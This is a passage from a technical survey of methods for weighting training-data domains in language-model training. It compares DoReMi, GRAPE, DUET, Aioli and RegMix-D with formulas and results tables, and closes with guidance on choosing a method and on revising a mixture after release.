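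Later studies had mixed results. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, 2026) found that DoReMi's weights swung widely throughout training. Language models usually see each text only once, so every update relies on a new, noisy batch, and the average weights may not settle until training has used much of the data. Methods that predict the best mixture from small runs also have problems. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of some domains' losses reversed with ten times as much data.

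In another comparison from 2026, billion-parameter models trained on the Pile averaged 47.1 per cent on 13 benchmarks with DoReMi's weights, 44.8 with the Pile's original, hand-chosen weights and 47.4 with RegMix's. The original weights are not a strong baseline, but in the *Aioli* experiments DoReMi was compared with equal shares and did much worse on some datasets.

### When the tasks are known but not their proportions

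A developer may know that people will use a model for science questions, logic and common sense, but not how often they will use it for each. Most mixture methods would minimise the average loss over these tasks, and tasks with large losses can dominate that average.

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, use two sets of weights, one for the target tasks and one for the training domains. They measure progress on task $n$ by how much its loss $\ell_n$ falls in one step, relative to its current value:

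$$r_n=\frac{\ell_n(\theta_t)-\ell_n(\theta_{t+1})}{\ell_n(\theta_t)}$$

If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's from 1.0 to 0.95, the relative improvements are 2.5 and 5 per cent, so the first task is improving more slowly. In absolute terms, the second task, which has the lower loss, is improving more slowly and would get more weight.

GRAPE looks for domain weights $\alpha$ that give the best progress on whichever tasks are improving least:

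$$\max_\alpha\,\min_z\,\sum_n z_n\,r_n(\alpha)$$

where $z_n$ is the weight of task $n$. Every 100 steps, the method first raises the weights of tasks that are improving slowly. It then compares the gradients of the training domains with those of the tasks, and raises the share of domains that push the model in a direction that would help the tasks with high weights. Both updates multiply the old weights by exponentials, as in group DRO.

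Fan and colleagues tested GRAPE on 20 topics of English text and six reasoning benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy. DoGE also uses gradients to choose domains but gives every task the same weight.

| Model size | Equal shares | DoGE | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 40.9% | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| 700 million parameters | 48.1% | 48.7% | 49.6% |

The larger model matched the final accuracy of equal shares with about 40 per cent fewer tokens. It also did at least as well as equal shares on all six tasks, though on one the difference was only 0.01 points. DoGE did better than equal shares on three of the six. In another experiment, the training data came from six widely used languages and the targets were eight other languages. GRAPE reached a lower perplexity than both DoGE and equal shares on all eight.

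With seven training domains and six tasks, the updates require about 15 per cent more gradient computations and raise peak memory by about 25 per cent. The developer also needs a validation set for every task. Fan and colleagues used the benchmarks' own validation sets, so their results do not show how well the method works on tasks the developer did not list.

GRAPE's relative measure does not fully solve the problem of unlearnable groups. A task that no training domain can improve also makes slow progress, so GRAPE keeps giving it weight. In the language experiment, Turkish had no close relative among the training languages and held a high weight for much of the run, though its perplexity did improve. Late in training, GRAPE concentrated weight on a single hard task for the 700-million-parameter model but spread it over several for the smaller model. Its lead over equal shares was also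 smaller for the larger model, at 1.5 points compared with 3.3, although that model had more training data.

### When only feedback is available

If users' conversations are encrypted, a developer may have no examples of the target data, only users' ratings or the time they spend with the model. *DUET* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a search for the mixture that scores best on this feedback, where each trial takes a lot of compute and each score is noisy.

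The search uses Bayesian optimisation. From the mixtures tried so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the loss $\mu(p)$ of any untried mixture $p$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(p)$ of that prediction. The next mixture to try is the one that minimises

$$\mu(p)-\beta\,\sigma(p)$$

where a larger $\beta$ encourages exploration. Suppose one candidate has a predicted loss of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.53 with an uncertainty of 0.10. With $\beta=1$, their values are 0.48 and 0.43, so the method tries the second. It might turn out to be much better, and testing it will also improve later predictions.

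DUET then fills each domain's share with examples that seem useful for learning that domain, fine-tunes a model on them, releases it for a round of feedback and records the score. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples from nine sources. Benchmark scores replaced user feedback, and random variation in the model's answers made them noisy. DUET found better mixtures than equal shares, DoReMi and a method that selects individual examples, even when the training data did not include the target's own domain. For example, encyclopedia text helped with school mathematics questions. Choosing the shares alone improved on an equal mixture, and selecting examples within each domain improved the results further.

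The search required fine-tuning and scoring 60 models, 50 on random mixtures and then one in each of 10 more rounds. That is practical with benchmarks, but few companies could release 60 versions of a model to users one after another. The team tested only fine-tuning and left pretraining to future work.

The theory gives little reason to trust such short searches. The proof bounds the average error after infinitely many rounds, and with one sampled dataset per mixture, as in the main experiments, that bound is above 12. An accuracy score can be off by at most 1, so the bound rules out no possible error, and the evidence for DUET is experimental.

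The Gaussian process also assumes that the same mixture gets the same score at any time, apart from noise. If users change during the search, old scores describe a target that no longer exists. A developer could discard old scores or give them less weight, but would then need to collect new ones more often.

### When the best shares change during training

Online methods adjust the mixture while the main model trains. Most of them measure how the model's loss responds to each domain and then move the shares in the direction that seems to help. Chen and colleagues showed in *Aioli* that several well-known methods make the same assumption about that response. Over a short stretch of training, the loss on domain $i$ changes by

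$$L_i^{\text{next}}=L_i-\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$. To lower the average loss, a method should raise the share of domains whose column of $A$ has a large sum:

$$p_j\leftarrow\frac{p_j\,e^{\eta\sum_iA_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\eta\sum_iA_{ik}}}$$

The straight-line assumption explained about 95 per cent of the variation in loss, but the methods estimate $A$ in different ways, and often badly. The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama. The table shows each method's average test perplexity minus the average from training on equal shares of each domain, so negative numbers are improvements.

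| Method | arXiv, Stack Exchange | GitHub, C4 | Books, Stack Exchange | arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | All seven domains | Extra full-length runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying ten mixtures | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.65 | −0.25 | +0.30 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Data Mixing Laws | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.64 | −0.60 | +0.24 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Skill-It | −0.33 | +0.55 | −0.73 | −0.57 | −0.20 | −0.18 | One per domain |
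| DoReMi | −0.31 | +5.30 | −0.22 | −0.39 | +6.90 | +0.70 | 2 |
| DoGE | +0.42 | +0.18 | −0.68 | +1.84 | +0.60 | +0.95 | 1 |
| Aioli | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.24 | 0 |

Every earlier method did worse than equal shares on at least one combination. DoReMi's two large failures both involved GitHub code, which made up 86 per cent of its mixture in one case and 71 per cent in the other.

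Chen and colleagues trace such errors to the estimates of $A$. DoReMi considers only how training on a domain affects that same domain, so all its other entries are zero. At one point in training on GitHub and C4, the researchers measured the full matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.119&0.027\\-0.010&0.104\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row shows the effect on GitHub's loss and the second shows the effect on C4's. Training on C4 also lowered GitHub's loss, while training on GitHub slightly raised C4's. The column sums are 0.109 for GitHub and 0.131 for C4, so C4 should get more weight. When the researchers fitted only the diagonal entries, they got 0.135 for GitHub and 0.098 for C4, which wrongly favours GitHub.

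Missing effects between domains are only part of the explanation. A version of Aioli that also ignored these effects still beat equal shares on all six combinations, by an average of 0.23 points, compared with 0.27 for the full method. DoReMi's large errors must therefore also come from the values it uses, since a high excess loss on a domain does not mean more data from that domain will lower the loss quickly. Across the methods and the smaller combinations, the accuracy of the estimated matrix explained about half of the variation in results.

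Aioli measures the full matrix $A$ during the main run. It divides training into 20 rounds. At the start of each round, it trains in short stretches that each favour one domain, and records how the validation loss on every domain changes. It then solves for $A$, updates the shares and trains on the new mixture for the rest of the round. The measurements took about 13 per cent of each round with two domains and about 29 per cent with three. The model still learns from the data in these stretches, so Aioli needs no extra training runs, though the repeated validation takes some compute.

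Aioli was the only method in the comparison to beat equal shares every time, but it lowered perplexity by only about 1 per cent. With all seven domains, its average share for each was between 14.0 and 14.4 per cent, which is almost equal. A version that measured the matrix once and then kept the mixture fixed did better there, improving perplexity by 0.33 points instead of 0.24. Over all six combinations, however, continuous updating improved perplexity by an average of 0.27 points, compared with 0.14 for the fixed version. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, Aioli beat equal shares by 0.28 and 0.40 points on the two combinations tested.

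Aioli was more useful for repairing mixtures chosen on short trial runs. When the other methods' searches were limited to half a full run, adding Aioli during the main run improved the result in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average. The largest gain was about 12 points, for a mixture from Data Mixing Laws that was far worse than equal shares. In that case, using equal shares would have recovered most of the loss.

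Lower perplexity did not lead to better benchmark scores. The Data Mixing Laws model had the worst perplexity on all seven domains but the highest average on eight benchmarks, at 33.3 per cent, compared with 31.1 for Aioli and 30.5 for equal shares. Nearly all of its lead over equal shares came from one set of yes-or-no questions, so the higher average is weak evidence that its mixture was better. Still, the results show that an online method can lower the loss it measures without improving what the developer cares about.

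Aioli's advantage also depended on the target. When the researchers trained on arXiv, books and GitHub and tested on Stack Exchange, every method beat equal shares. Aioli gained the least, 4.0 points, while methods that used extra runs gained 5.8 to 7.6.

### Planning a schedule from small runs

*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the small runs that RegMix already requires to choose a mixture that changes during training. RegMix records only each proxy model's final loss, while RegMix-D also uses the losses recorded during the run. It fits a function that predicts the loss at the next recorded step from the current step, mixture and loss. At each planned change of mixture, the developer searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted next loss.

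The offline version plans the whole schedule before the main run, feeding each predicted loss into the next prediction, so errors can build up. The online version uses the main model's measured loss at each switch. A large model has a lower loss than a proxy at the same stage, so the method first multiplies the measured loss by a correction factor. For a model 1,000 times the size of the proxies, the factor is $1000^{0.05}$, or about 1.41.

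The researchers trained billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from the Pile, switching the data mixture five times. The first of the six stages used the Pile's hand-chosen weights.

| Mixture | Proxy models | Average on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen | 0 | 44.8% |
| RegMix, fixed | 512 | 47.4% |
| RegMix-D, offline | 128 | 47.9% |
| RegMix-D, online | 128 | 48.2% |
| RegMix-D, offline | 512 | 48.1% |
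| RegMix-D, online | 512 | 48.4% |

RegMix-D did better than RegMix with a quarter of the proxy models, and all 26 versions that Zhao and colleagues tested with different settings also beat RegMix. The comparison did not include a fixed mixture with the schedule's average shares, so part of the gain may come from better average shares rather than from changing them over time. The method also minimises only the loss on web text, so a developer with several targets would have to extend it.

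Online methods adjust the mixture as the model changes, but they don't account for changes in what users ask for after release. Aioli, GRAPE and RegMix-D all measure losses on data collected before or during training, and those losses will stay the same even if people start asking for twice as much code.

### Choosing a method

The table is organized by what the developer knows. The costs come from the experiments and small-run studies described above and may differ at other scales.

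| Known about the target | Method to try | Extra cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reliable | Equal shares or shares by size | None | Gives too little to a domain that turns out to matter |
| The domain shares, with plenty of data | A fixed mixture with those shares | None | The shares change |
| A sample of its text or tasks | A fixed mixture from small runs | About three proxy runs per domain | The sample does not represent later use |
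| Only the possible groups, with labelled examples | Group DRO with strong regularisation | Under 5% more training time, plus labels | Noisy or unlearnable groups take over |
| Only the training domains of a language model | Equal shares first, then DoReMi as a candidate | Two small models | Weights are unstable and can be far worse than equal shares |
| The tasks but not their proportions | GRAPE | About 15% more gradient computations | One hard task dominates |
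| Only scores from use | DUET | Dozens of trained and scored models | Users change during the search |
| The target, but the best shares change in training | Aioli, or RegMix-D after a RegMix search | Aioli needs frequent validation, RegMix-D 128 or more proxies | Gains are small or limited to the measured loss |

With any method, the developer should also train a comparison model on equal shares of each data source or on shares proportional to each source's size. A more elaborate method is worth using if it beats these simple mixtures on held-out target data by more than the difference between repeated runs of the same mixture.

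If two rows apply, a sample of the target is usually more useful. Worst-case methods give up some average performance to protect against proportions that may never occur. A developer who can collect even a few hundred real requests can find out which proportions are plausible.

### When to revise a mixture after release

A new mixture can help only if the model is trained further, so the developer has to weigh the likely gain against the cost of that training. Small changes in use rarely justify more training. In the earlier example with two tasks, if the first task's share of use falls from the planned 80 per cent to 70, the old mixture's loss is 0.012 above the best possible. If the share falls to 50 per cent, a drop three times as large, the gap is 0.092, more than seven times as large.

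The developer can calculate this before release and decide in advance which share would justify retraining. After that, the following signals should prompt a review:

- Fresh requests no longer match the planned shares. The developer can sort a random sample of recent requests by task and put the new shares into the function fitted to the small runs. If the predicted gain from a new mixture is larger than the function's usual error and worth the training cost, the mixture needs revising.
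- Quality falls on recent labelled requests but not on the original test set. The target has probably changed. If the correct answers have changed, the model needs newer data, not just new shares.
- Users ask about something that the training pool does not cover. The developer then has to add a source before setting its share.
- The loss-gap diagnostic gives a high value on recent requests.
- The next training run will be much longer, use a larger model or draw on different sources.

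A change in the inputs alone, as measured by a classifier or a divergence, is a reason to label some recent requests before deciding whether to retrain. Falling ratings are also ambiguous, because users may have come to expect more or started asking harder questions. If the developer has only ratings, randomly assigning users to the old and new versions over the same period gives a fairer comparison than ratings from different months.

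Before replacing the mixture, the developer should continue training two copies of the model for the same number of tokens, one with the old mixture weights and one with the new. Both copies should have access to the same recent data, because otherwise an improvement could come from newer text rather than the new weights. The developer can then compare the copies on recent requests that were not used to choose the new weights, and on the older tasks that users still need.
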